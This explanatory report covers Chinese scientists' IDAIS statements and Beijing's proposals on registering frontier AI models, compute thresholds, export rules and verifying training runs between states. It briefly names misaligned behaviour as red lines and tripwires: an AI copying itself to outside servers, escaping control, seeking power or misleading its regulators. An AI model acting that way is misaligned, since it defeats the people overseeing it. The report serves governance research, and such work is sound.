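# Registration, verification and international oversight of AI: Chinese scientists' statements and Beijing's governance proposals

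## The two groups of texts and the terms they use

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Few companies can build one, and most of them are American or Chinese. Since 2023, scientists and governments have argued over who should oversee the development of these models. Leading Chinese computer scientists have signed joint statements with Western colleagues that ask governments to register frontier models, let independent auditors examine them, and set up an international body to help check whether developers and states follow the rules. Over the same period, the Chinese government has published its own proposals, which give the United Nations the central role and stress respect for national sovereignty. In July 2026 it also founded an intergovernmental AI organisation in Shanghai.

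Observers abroad sometimes treat the two groups of texts as one. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns on AI risk, gathers statements by the Chinese government and by prominent individuals as evidence of a shared wish to coordinate. The collection is useful, but a professor's signature on a statement commits different people to different things than a president's speech does.

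### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The scientists' statements come from a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS. Four people founded the series. Andrew Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Zhang Ya-Qin was president of the search company Baidu before founding Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, also won the Turing Award. Stuart Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley.

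They first met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The organisers released the statement on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Further meetings followed in Beijing (March 2024), Venice (September 2024), Shanghai (July 2025) and London (April 2026). The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, runs the series with local hosts, which in Shanghai were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to IDAIS, the forum takes no money from corporate AI labs.

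IDAIS is a Track II dialogue, the diplomats' term for talks between unofficial experts from different countries. The results of such talks bind no government. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, explain that participants may have close links to their governments but speak in a personal capacity. They wrote the report as a guide for organisers, and Fynn Heide went on to co-found the Safe AI Forum, so it gives a fair idea of the thinking behind the meetings. They advise organisers to have participants work on questions together instead of negotiating, to keep who said what confidential, and to consider publishing an account afterwards. If American and Chinese experts each believe that nobody in the other country takes the danger seriously, each side has a reason to skip safety measures that it expects the other not to match. A public text signed by experts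 from both countries weakens that belief.

Joint statements are an awkward source for what Chinese scientists think, though. IDAIS publishes the finished texts and the signatories' names, but no record of who proposed a clause or who compromised on it. The Chinese signatories publicly accepted the demands in these statements, but they may not have thought of them or chosen the same words themselves. Yao's own speeches are better evidence of his views. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, he told the audience that without action "we are going to be eliminated".

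The London statement's wording differs slightly between English and Chinese. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), posted by Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, gives an official Chinese translation above the English original. The English text closes with trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake; the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The English footnote on "non-state actors" covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese footnote defines them as actors without government authorisation. These differences do not change what the signatories ask for, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on any single word.

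The statements' influence within the Chinese government is harder to judge. Zhang claimed in FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, had used them as a reference in making policy. IDAIS reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement when the scientists presented it. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the project, and neither mentions a specific rule that changed as a result.

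### The Chinese signatories and the state

Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants in such dialogues to have closer government ties, on average, than American ones, and thought this might limit what they could say. They cited the precedent of the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings of scientists on nuclear weapons, where the Soviet participants were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs. However, the Chinese signatories of the IDAIS statements differ in how close they are to the state.

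Yao, Zhang and Zeng Yi are working scientists. Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy, and studies brain-inspired AI. Their posts do not make them officials, but *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Chinese academics as main channels for policy ideas, often as advisers to senior leaders. It also notes that university presidents are generally Communist Party officials. Xi Jinping has sent Yao a public letter praising his scientific work. Zeng sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance policy, and he served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

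Xue Lan, a policy scholar who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, is closer to government. He is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired a science ministry advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including the rule that AI must always remain under human control. In April 2026 he spoke on Capitol Hill at a public meeting on existential risk convened by Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). Fu Ying, a career diplomat who rose to vice foreign minister, now leads a Tsinghua centre for international security that has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security.

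Wei Kai and Hu Naying are the closest to the government. Both work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under the industry ministry. CAICT also evaluates AI models, and Wei directs its AI institute.

| Signatory | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | yes | yes | yes (see below) | yes |
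| Zeng Yi | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Xue Lan | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Fu Ying | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Wei Kai and Hu Naying (CAICT) | no | no | no | yes |

Zhang's name is missing from the list under the Venice statement, but his IDAIS profile lists him as a Venice signatory. Yao, Zhang and the other two founders signed again in London in 2026, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

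The share of signatories from Chinese institutions varies considerably between meetings. The lists that IDAIS publishes show four of 19 at Oxford, 13 of 24 in Beijing, about a third in Venice and 15 of 32 in Shanghai. The Beijing signatories include the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. Both companies develop large language models and would be subject to a registration rule, which makes it hard to dismiss the Chinese participation as nominal. The state also had a part in the Beijing meeting. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) names the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as a co-host, and Guest and colleagues describe the academy as a quasi-government organisation with central and municipal funding.

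The line between private and official roles has blurred further since February 2025, when a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues count Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng among the people who built it. Its main function is to represent China in international talks on AI, and they found its exact relationship to the government unclear. The same person may therefore sign a text as a private scientist and speak at a meeting as something close to a representative of the Chinese state. Some documents specify which role applies. Yao, Zhang and Xue sat on the steering committee for *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a separate text from a scientific exchange on AI safety, which carries a notice that contributors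 give their views as individuals.

### Four ranks of official text

The government's own texts also differ in how far they commit anyone. A leader's initiative ranks lowest. It sets out one government's position, which other states may welcome without taking on any duties. China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative in this form in October 2023.

The host of a conference issues a chair's statement in the chair's name, normally without asking the guests to vote on it or sign it. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) reproduces the one from the July 2026 meeting in Shanghai, where Xi gave the keynote address. The president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand attended, but their attendance does not commit their countries to the statement.

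An action plan is more specific and lists measures for governments, companies or international organisations to take, usually voluntarily. China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same annual conference in July 2025. *Special Edition*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, covers both the plan and the IDAIS statement that scientists had just signed on the sidelines of the event. The two texts are easy to confuse because they came out in the same city and month, but the plan is government policy, while the scientists' statement is not binding on anyone.

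A treaty ranks highest because it creates legal duties for the states that consent to it, often by ratifying it at home after their representatives have signed. The agreement behind the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with 29 founding signatories, is a treaty. But rank alone does not determine what a text requires. A treaty may set up a headquarters and a budget without giving anyone the power to check anything, and a lower-ranking action plan may describe a test in detail.

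### From registration to inspection

The scientists and the officials both write about safety, testing and cooperation, but those words can refer to anything from a form sent to a ministry to a team of inspectors in a server hall. Five narrower terms help distinguish these measures. The table lists them roughly in order of how much an outsider gets to see, and applies each to Kite, an imagined model that a company in Shenzhen is developing.

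| Term | What the outsider gets | The case of Kite |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A declaration that a model or training run exists, usually above a threshold of computing power or capability | The company notifies a regulator that it will train Kite with more computing power than the threshold. |
| Disclosure | Information about the model, supplied by the developer | The company sends the regulator Kite's test results and a report on each serious incident. |
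| Audit | The developer's evidence, opened to an independent examiner | An outside firm works through the company's safety case for Kite and repeats some of the tests. |
| Compliance verification | Evidence that a declaration is true and that the developer is keeping a rule | The regulator compares the computing power declared for Kite with the electricity that the data centre used. |
| Intrusive verification | Access to sites, chips, records, staff or model weights | Inspectors enter the data centre, read the chips' logs, question engineers and run their own tests on Kite's weights. |

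A safety case is a developer's structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to train further or deploy. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model.

The middle of the order is not strict. An auditor who reads the safety case learns more about Kite than a regulator who looks at electricity bills. But the company prepared the safety case, not the bills, so the bills can expose a false declaration that a well-written safety case would hide. Intrusive verification, the part of compliance verification that gives the checker inside access, can catch more, such as an undeclared second training run or a dangerous ability that the company's own tests missed.

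An oversight body is an institution with a mandate to check developers or states, so it could use any of these methods. In Kite's case, it could demand the company's evidence and rule on whether it had complied, whereas a forum or training centre could only invite the company to a meeting. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that about 400 scientists asked in October 2026 for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a registry of serious incidents.

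All of this is compatible with sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its own territory, as long as the inspectors are Chinese. A ministry that sends its own inspectors into a data centre in Shenzhen is exercising sovereignty. Inspectors who work for a foreign government, or for an international body in which foreign governments have a vote, can enter only if Beijing agrees, and once they are inside, Beijing no longer decides alone what they ask for or conclude. They may also see things unrelated to Kite, such as a military customer's work on the same servers or the failure rate of Chinese-made chips. If they find that the company broke a rule, other governments can act on the finding.

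A state can consent to such checks by treaty, and giving that consent is a sovereign act. But asking a government to accept foreign inspection is a much larger request than asking it to inspect its own companies, even where the foreign inspector would see exactly what the Chinese one sees. Letting a foreign registry receive a notice about Kite is a far smaller request. The scientists' proposals reflect this difference. IT-Online's *Scientists call for global AI action to avert catastrophe* (2024) summarizes the Venice statement as leaving registration and safety cases to each country's domestic authorities, and listing the means for one state to verify another's claims as a subject for research.

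## The Oxford and Beijing statements, 2023–2024: registering frontier models

Registration is the first regulatory demand in both of the earliest IDAIS statements. The Oxford signatories wanted governments to know which powerful models exist. Less than five months later, the Beijing signatories asked for registration of training runs as well as models, and for an international audit that would determine who gets access to foreign markets.

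### The Oxford list

The Oxford signatories addressed their regulatory demands to national governments. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, contains the text in English and Chinese. The signatories recommend mandatory registration for the "creation, sale or use" of models above a capability threshold, "including open-source copies and derivatives". The company that trains Kite, the imagined model from Shenzhen, could therefore have to register it, as could a cloud provider that sells access to it and perhaps a bank that runs it. They would presumably file with an authority in their own country, but the signatories name no authority, deadline or threshold.

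They wanted registration to give governments "critical and currently missing visibility into emerging risks". With a register alone, the Chinese government would know that Kite exists and who is responsible for it. The other demands would give it more information. Monitoring large data centres could reveal undeclared training runs, and incident tracking would show what goes wrong after release. Independent auditors would examine the model's safety and the developer's information security, which determines how easily someone could steal the weights. Developers would also have to share risk assessments and predictions of how their systems will behave in outside tests and after release. A regulator could compare those predictions with the results, and repeated errors would show that a developer does not understand its own model.

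Beyond registration, the signatories wanted developers of the most advanced models to show "to regulators' satisfaction", during training and before deployment, that the system will not cross defined red lines. The Chinese version adds that developers do this to obtain the regulator's approval. That sounds more like a licence, because the regulator can refuse, whereas a company that only has to register can proceed once it has filed the form. Russell likewise said in the press release that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems".

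### How a registry would work

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed design for such a registry. The paper is not an IDAIS document, but one of its four authors, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, signed both the Oxford and Beijing statements.

In this design, a developer registers a model with its national government before releasing it to the public. The entry covers the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, its general architecture, the security around its key components, any safety test results, and whether the developer will publish the weights. The government keeps commercially sensitive parts confidential. Officials would then know whom to call in an emergency and which models a new rule would affect, and they could forecast the next generation of models from trends in the entries.

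Deciding what counts as one model is difficult. OpenAI's GPT-3 began as a group of eight models, and McKernon and colleagues count at least fifty now called GPT-3. The researchers propose letting a developer register a family of models and report fully only on its most capable members. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the previous best by, say, 20 per cent in size, training compute or data. The strictest requirement for any member would apply to the whole family, to stop developers from putting all their models into one.

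Developers who failed to register would pay a fine set as a percentage of turnover. Business customers would also have to check that a model is on the register before using it, so an unregistered developer would lose sales. This should work well against missing entries but less well against false ones, because a bank can see that Kite has an entry but cannot check the computing power declared in it. American authorities inspect organisations registered for dangerous pathogens and toxins to confirm what they have declared.

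McKernon and colleagues would keep licensing out of the registry because they consider safety tests still too immature to justify mandatory standards. This is a more modest position than the Oxford signatories took. They accept that a model can do harm before release, for instance if it escapes control during testing or is stolen, and point out that American drug developers must register a new drug before clinical trials begin. But early filings would be less reliable because developers do not yet know what their models can do. Many experimental models also never reach the public. They therefore propose registration before release and would leave earlier oversight until governments have the staff for it.

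### What Beijing added

The Beijing signatories chose the earlier point. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they call on governments to "immediately implement domestic registration for AI models and training runs" above certain thresholds. A regulator could then learn about Kite during training, while there is still time to ask for tests or stop the run. The signatories say governments should gain both visibility into "the most advanced AI in their borders" and "levers to stem distribution and ...".

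National regulators should also adopt "globally aligned requirements" to keep AI systems from crossing five red lines. No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, unduly increase its power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or autonomously carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks. Nor should it consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to do any of these things. Developers would have to prove that their systems stay within these limits. Aligned rules would stop a developer from moving a forbidden project to a country that permits it.

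The most ambitious demand is that access to global markets should depend on "domestic regulations meeting these global standards", as determined by "an international audit". The auditors would assess a country's regulations, whereas those in the Oxford text would assess a company and its model. Kite could therefore be sold abroad without any foreign inspector having examined it, provided China passed. If China failed, every Chinese developer would presumably lose foreign customers, even one whose model was safe. This gives companies a reason to press their own government for good rules, but little reason to do so for a model intended only for the Chinese market, and none for a military one.

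The Beijing statement, however, leaves out parts of the Oxford statement. It does not call for data-centre monitoring, incident tracking or independent audits of individual developers, and it does not mention open-source copies. IDAIS describes its list of red lines as open to additions but does not explain these omissions. A government that wanted the full programme would have to combine the two statements.

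### Where to set the threshold

The Oxford signatories wanted registration above a capability threshold. In Beijing they asked for "compute or capability thresholds".

A compute threshold refers to the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common estimate is six operations for each parameter and each token of training data. Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. If Kite has 100 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens, the total is

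6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This would put Kite just above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, but well below the 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked. The developer can do this calculation before training begins, and a regulator can roughly check the result using the number of chips and how long they ran.

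A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as its score on a test of hacking or self-replication. This is much closer to what the signatories worry about, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until there is a model to test.

Compute thresholds go out of date because the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10²⁵ in two years at the low end of that range, and less than 3 × 10²² at the high end, an amount within reach of far more developers. Governments can lower the threshold, but dangerous training may eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. The EU's threshold covered a handful of models when legislators passed the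 AI Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* cites estimates that it will cover hundreds within a few years.

Developers can also get a capable model without a large training run of their own. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate the abilities of a large one that someone else trained. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The same paper quotes the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

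Computation after training is perhaps the most awkward problem. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best one. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability which would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model uses enough computation when it answers. These figures are illustrative, but a hundredfold reduction would put a model far below any threshold in use. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes counting both kinds of computation, as a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute (the compute used to run the finished model). This is a sensible measure of capability, but it is harder to use as a trigger for registration because users decide how much computation to spend on each task after the developer has filed the form.

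Capability thresholds avoid most of these problems but can take effect too late. Testers can miss abilities they don't look for, and a model may acquire new ones when someone connects it to software tools and a long-term memory. McKernon and colleagues judged the tests of 2024 inadequate for deciding which models belong on a register. Developers also have a reason not to run a test if a bad result triggers registration.

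The usual reply is to combine compute and capability thresholds. Ansari treats training compute as a "pre-screen", and McKernon and colleagues would register any model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, 10¹⁴ tokens of data or 10¹² active parameters. They would lower the compute threshold to 10²³ FLOP for models that specialise in high-risk fields such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or that have shown they can make such work easier. A government could then use compute to identify large training runs early, and use test results to decide how strictly to supervise each model and to register small models that turn out to be dangerous. The Beijing wording allows this, although "compute or capability" could also mean that each government may choose between them.

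A Chinese draft rule from October 2026 shows why a compute threshold alone is not enough for a registry. The commerce and science ministries proposed controls on exports of core AI technology, including model weights, for large models that meet any of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on measures such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model met the compute condition, though four exceeded 2 trillion parameters. The most compute any of them had used was about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a registry that relied only on the American compute threshold would have included no Chinese models. Chinese labs are short of computing power and often build very large models that use only a small part of the network for each task, which keeps the FLOP count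 down.

The additional conditions also have weaknesses. A lab can avoid the parameter threshold by designing a model with slightly fewer than 2 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk points out that ranking organisations often disagree and that the usage measure could include fairly weak models. No combination of conditions will cover a small, cheaply trained model with a dangerous ability that nobody has tested for.

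### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. If developers of a closed model discover that the model can help design a pathogen, they can switch off access. But Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that withdrawing an open-weight model's weights after release would have no practical effect, since copies would remain online.

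The Oxford demand that governments be able to terminate a dangerous system, "including all copies", is therefore unrealistic for any open-weight model that many people have already downloaded. Registering copies and derivatives is more feasible, since a government could require cloud providers and large companies to register the versions they run, or to use only versions already on the register. But it would have little chance of finding someone who has fine-tuned a copy on a private computer, and could not compel that person to register if they live abroad.

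Registration can still help if it comes early enough. McKernon and colleagues argue that regulators must check open models before release, and to a higher standard than closed ones. A developer would have to declare that it intends to publish the weights while there is still time to test the model and delay the release. If it registered only on the day of publication, the regulator would have a record of the decision but could no longer change it.

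Such a rule would affect China's developers more than anyone else's. According to Transpacifica, Chinese labs supply practically all of the world's up-to-date open models. One of these labs is Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, whose chief executive signed the Beijing statement. Openness has won these companies users and trust abroad, and a government that held back their best models would take away one of their main advantages. But restricting open weights would do more for safety in China than in a country whose companies mostly keep their models closed.

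Beijing has begun to register exports of some of this technology. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), announced by the commerce and science ministries on 16 October 2026, requires companies to register before they transfer any of 23 listed kinds of AI technology abroad or license it for use there. They must declare the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the deal's expected value. The rule excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. This export register is separate from China's domestic filing system for AI services.

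The stated aims overlap with the scientists' aims. A ministry spokesperson, quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), said the controls should prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control". But the information MOFCOM lists is mostly commercial and does not include safety tests or training compute, and a model that never leaves China needs no entry. The Chinese law firm JT&N stresses in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that registration is not the same as an export licence. The licensing rules were still a proposal on 3 December 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

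It is also unclear how the interim rule applies to a new open-weight release, which has no contract and no single recipient. According to ChinaTalk, the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says that the range of activities companies must register is unsettled.

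The procedure appears light so far. Six days after the announcement, an account linked to the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "the procedures for open-sourcing", according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). A thorough safety review would be difficult in that time, unless it had started earlier. The ministries also propose automatic licences for some open-source exports. China now has a possible means of controlling the distribution of open weights, but there is little evidence so far that officials intend to use it to hold back a dangerous model.

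### What a state could do alone

China and the United States could each carry out most of the Oxford list on their own, but the Beijing additions depend more on other states.

| Demand | Statement | What a government needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of models | Oxford and Beijing | Nothing, for developers and data centres on its territory |
| Registration of training runs | Beijing | The same |
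| Data-centre monitoring, incident tracking, independent audits of developers | Oxford | Nothing, for domestic sites and companies |
| Termination of all copies of a system | Oxford | Help from every country where copies are running |
| Globally aligned rules | Beijing | Agreement on the content of the rules |
| Market access tied to an international audit | Beijing | Agreement on the audit, and access for the auditors |

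Even a national registry has gaps when developers train models abroad. If the company behind Kite rents a data centre in Malaysia, the Chinese regulator has to rely on the company's own account of the training run or ask the Malaysian authorities for help. McKernon and colleagues suggest that countries could recognise each other's registrations, which would spare developers from filing the same information repeatedly. Each government would then rely on entries that another government may not have checked.

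States must negotiate to align their rules, but they do not need inspections to do so. They could agree on a common compute threshold by treaty, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes, and each could then enforce it at home.

The Beijing signatories did not specify what the international auditors would check, which determines how much access they would need. If they only read a country's laws, they would need only a good translation, but a government could pass with rules that it never enforces. To find out whether the Chinese regulator actually examines models like Kite, they would have to see its case files, which contain the company's test results and details of its security. Checking that those files are accurate would require someone from outside China to inspect the company's own records or the data centre.

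## The Venice statement, 2024: an international body and verification between states

The Beijing signatories left open whether international auditors would only read a country's laws or also check that its regulator applies them. Six months later the scientists met in Venice to discuss how to enforce the red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. There they chose to have auditors check both, though not immediately. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which came out of the meeting, is the most complete institutional design that Chinese scientists have signed. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI, among the signatories, so someone from a company that would have to follow the rules again took part. Ten days after the meeting, Zhang Ya-Qin's institute,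 Tsinghua AIR, posted the organisers' announcement on its website as *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024).

### An international body of safety authorities

The signatories want each government to set up an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks on its territory. These authorities would then meet in an international body, draw up a global contingency plan for severe incidents, and cooperate on "the development and auditing of AI safety regulations across different jurisdictions".

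The body would ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure and tripwires. A tripwire is a warning sign that triggers a response, and both are agreed in advance. If Kite, the imagined model from Shenzhen, copied itself to an outside server during a test, its developer might have to stop training and call the Chinese authority, which would alert its counterparts abroad.

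The signatories use the strong word "ensure" but barely describe the body's powers. They don't say which states would belong, how they would vote, who would pay, or whether the body could send anyone into a country that ignored it. The body would deal with governments, which would deal with developers. For example, China would keep the register entry for Kite, and the body would need to know only that China has a register and uses it.

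It is also unclear how soon the auditing would start. Gardels's Noema article, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, gives the recommendations in slightly different words, with "eventual auditing" where IDAIS has only "auditing". The Noema version may be an earlier draft. In both versions, the body could "over time" set standards for verification methods and commit to using those methods to enforce each country's safety rules. It would then be an oversight body, because it would check how the Chinese regulator had treated Kite.

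The body would have no police, so states would enforce the rules on each other through incentives and penalties. IDAIS gives one example, making access to markets depend on compliance with global standards. If the body found that China had let Kite go on sale without the required safety evidence, other members could bar Kite from their markets until China corrected the fault. Governments already control what companies sell on their territory, so they could impose this penalty without an international court.

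The Beijing signatories had asked outright for a link between audits and markets, which the Venice statement left as something states could add later. Such a link has weaknesses that the signatories do not discuss. A government that wants to protect a domestic company has a reason to find fault with a foreign rival's safety evidence, and the signatories propose no neutral judge for such disputes. A ban would also hurt the country that imposes it, since businesses that have built products on Kite would lose them. The threat of a ban therefore becomes less believable as more customers abroad use a model.

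### What developers would have to show

Under the statement's second part, the Safety Assurance Framework, developers must demonstrate to "domestic authorities" that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. How much they have to demonstrate depends on early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability that suggest a model is close to a red line. For the red line on weapons of mass destruction, such a threshold might be the point at which Kite helps trained chemists noticeably more than a textbook does. Limited testing would be enough until a model reached that threshold, after which the developer would need a safety case.

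The signatories want more than test results because testing gives only "a coarse-grained understanding of a model". They therefore want a safety case to be a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. For sufficiently advanced systems, it should also cover the company, including its incentives and who is accountable for decisions.

This is a very high standard. Aircraft engineers can use physics and decades of records to estimate how often a part will fail, but nobody has a comparable theory for large AI models, and the signatories concede that the science needed to control such systems does not yet exist. The version that Gardels printed requires the developer to show "a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner", but does not specify how low the probability must be.

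The signatories also want states to require independent audits before a model's release, by third parties with sufficient access to the developer's "staff, systems and records". This is the most intrusive measure they want states to introduce now, but nothing in the text prevents Beijing from giving the job to a Chinese firm that a Chinese ministry has approved. For models above the early-warning thresholds, states could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment.

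Checks would continue after release, with automated assessments of the model's behaviour, central databases of incidents, and reports on its use in critical systems. Software could test whether the safety case's assumptions still hold while the model is running. For example, if Kite's safety case assumes that Kite has no access to a power grid's controls, a program could check for a connection and shut Kite down if it finds one. This would not cover copies of an open-weight model that users run themselves.

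The signatories want states to recognise each other's national frameworks, even if those frameworks differ. This requires verification between states, because a foreign regulator that accepts China's approval of Kite needs some reason to believe that the Chinese review was honest.

### What the signatories leave for later

The statement contains several timetables, all without dates.

| Timing | What the signatories want |
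|---|---|
| Now | National safety authorities and an international body that brings them together; registration, disclosure and tripwires; safety cases, testing and third-party audits under domestic rules; funds for verification research |
| "Over time" | Standards for verification, which the international body uses to enforce national frameworks, with market access as a possible penalty |
| "In the future" | Methods that let states check each other's safety claims, including declarations of large training runs |
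| "Eventually" | Comprehensive verification through audits, software and hardware |
| "In the longer term" | An international regime that prevents the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks |

Even the immediate proposals are tentative, since they describe processes that the international community "should consider setting up". A government could do everything in the first row without admitting any foreign inspectors.

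The delay had a good technical reason, since nobody had reliable methods for one state to check another's training runs. The signatories therefore proposed Global AI Safety and Verification Funds to develop them. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay, and the funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of worldwide spending on AI research and development. Gardels's version sets the target at a third. Researchers would first build tools that let a state check a developer's test results and safety measures. The same tools might later let the United States check what China says about Kite, and let China check American claims. International teams would build the tools and try to break them, so that no country had to trust another's invention.

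The order was also politically convenient, because it let Chinese scientists endorse verification between states without asking Beijing to accept inspections straight away. Without a record of the drafting, it is impossible to tell which reason mattered more. But the signatories warn that catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time", and they name no event or capability that would prompt governments to move from one row of the table to the next.

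### Three ways to check a training run

IDAIS names three routes to comprehensive verification: third-party governance such as independent audits, software such as audit trails, and hardware such as mechanisms on AI chips. Researchers have since worked on all three. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the basic task as finding out where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. The longer paper behind it, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), includes an approach to verifying that all frontier development follows a safety case, which is close to what the Venice framework would require between states.

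*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions. Did the developer train its declared models as it claims? Do those models pass the required tests? Did the declared data centres do any other large-scale work? Does anyone have large numbers of undeclared chips? A violator would exploit the question that verifiers answer worst, so good answers to three do not make up for a bad answer to the fourth.

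Human auditors can contribute to all four answers. They can compare a developer's claims with chip invoices and electricity bills, interview staff, and walk through the building. Their great advantage is noticing things nobody thought to measure. But they also see and remember more than they need to. An auditor who inspects Kite's training records may learn ideas that a rival company would pay for.

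An audit trail is a record that the developer's software makes during training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the best-known proposal, proof of training, roughly as follows. At regular intervals, the developer saves a copy of the half-trained model and records which data it will use next. It also gives the checker a hash of each copy, a short code computed from the file. Nobody can reconstruct the model from the hash, but any change to the file would produce a different hash, so the developer cannot substitute a false copy later. The checker then picks a few stretches of the run, repeats the training for each one from the saved copy at its start, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy.

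If the results match, the checker knows that this part of the declared run happened as described. But the method cannot detect a second run for which the developer kept no records. Repeating the training also requires the weights and training data, which are the company's most valuable secrets.

Hardware mechanisms could count the operations AI chips perform without relying on the developer's records. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has such counters, but they were built for debugging, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them. A stronger design places a second processor beside the AI chip in a sealed case. The second processor monitors the chip's instructions and data, and wipes its own secret keys if someone opens the case.

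A device that monitors everything a chip does would also be well suited to espionage. Some designs go further and slow or disable the chip unless an outside authority keeps renewing its licence. Beijing might find a foreign-controlled off switch in a Chinese data centre harder to accept than a visiting inspector. The American government would also have to trust mechanisms in Huawei's chips, and the Chinese government those in Nvidia's, and neither could easily check that they work as claimed. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), nobody can examine the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

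Harack and colleagues therefore see more promise in devices outside the chip, such as taps on network cables. These are simple enough to make in older factories, so the two sides could build them together or take them apart for inspection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one version. The checker records a hash and a timestamp for all data that enters or leaves a data centre, and the developer must later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. Unexplained traffic would point to undeclared work.

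### Which methods are ready

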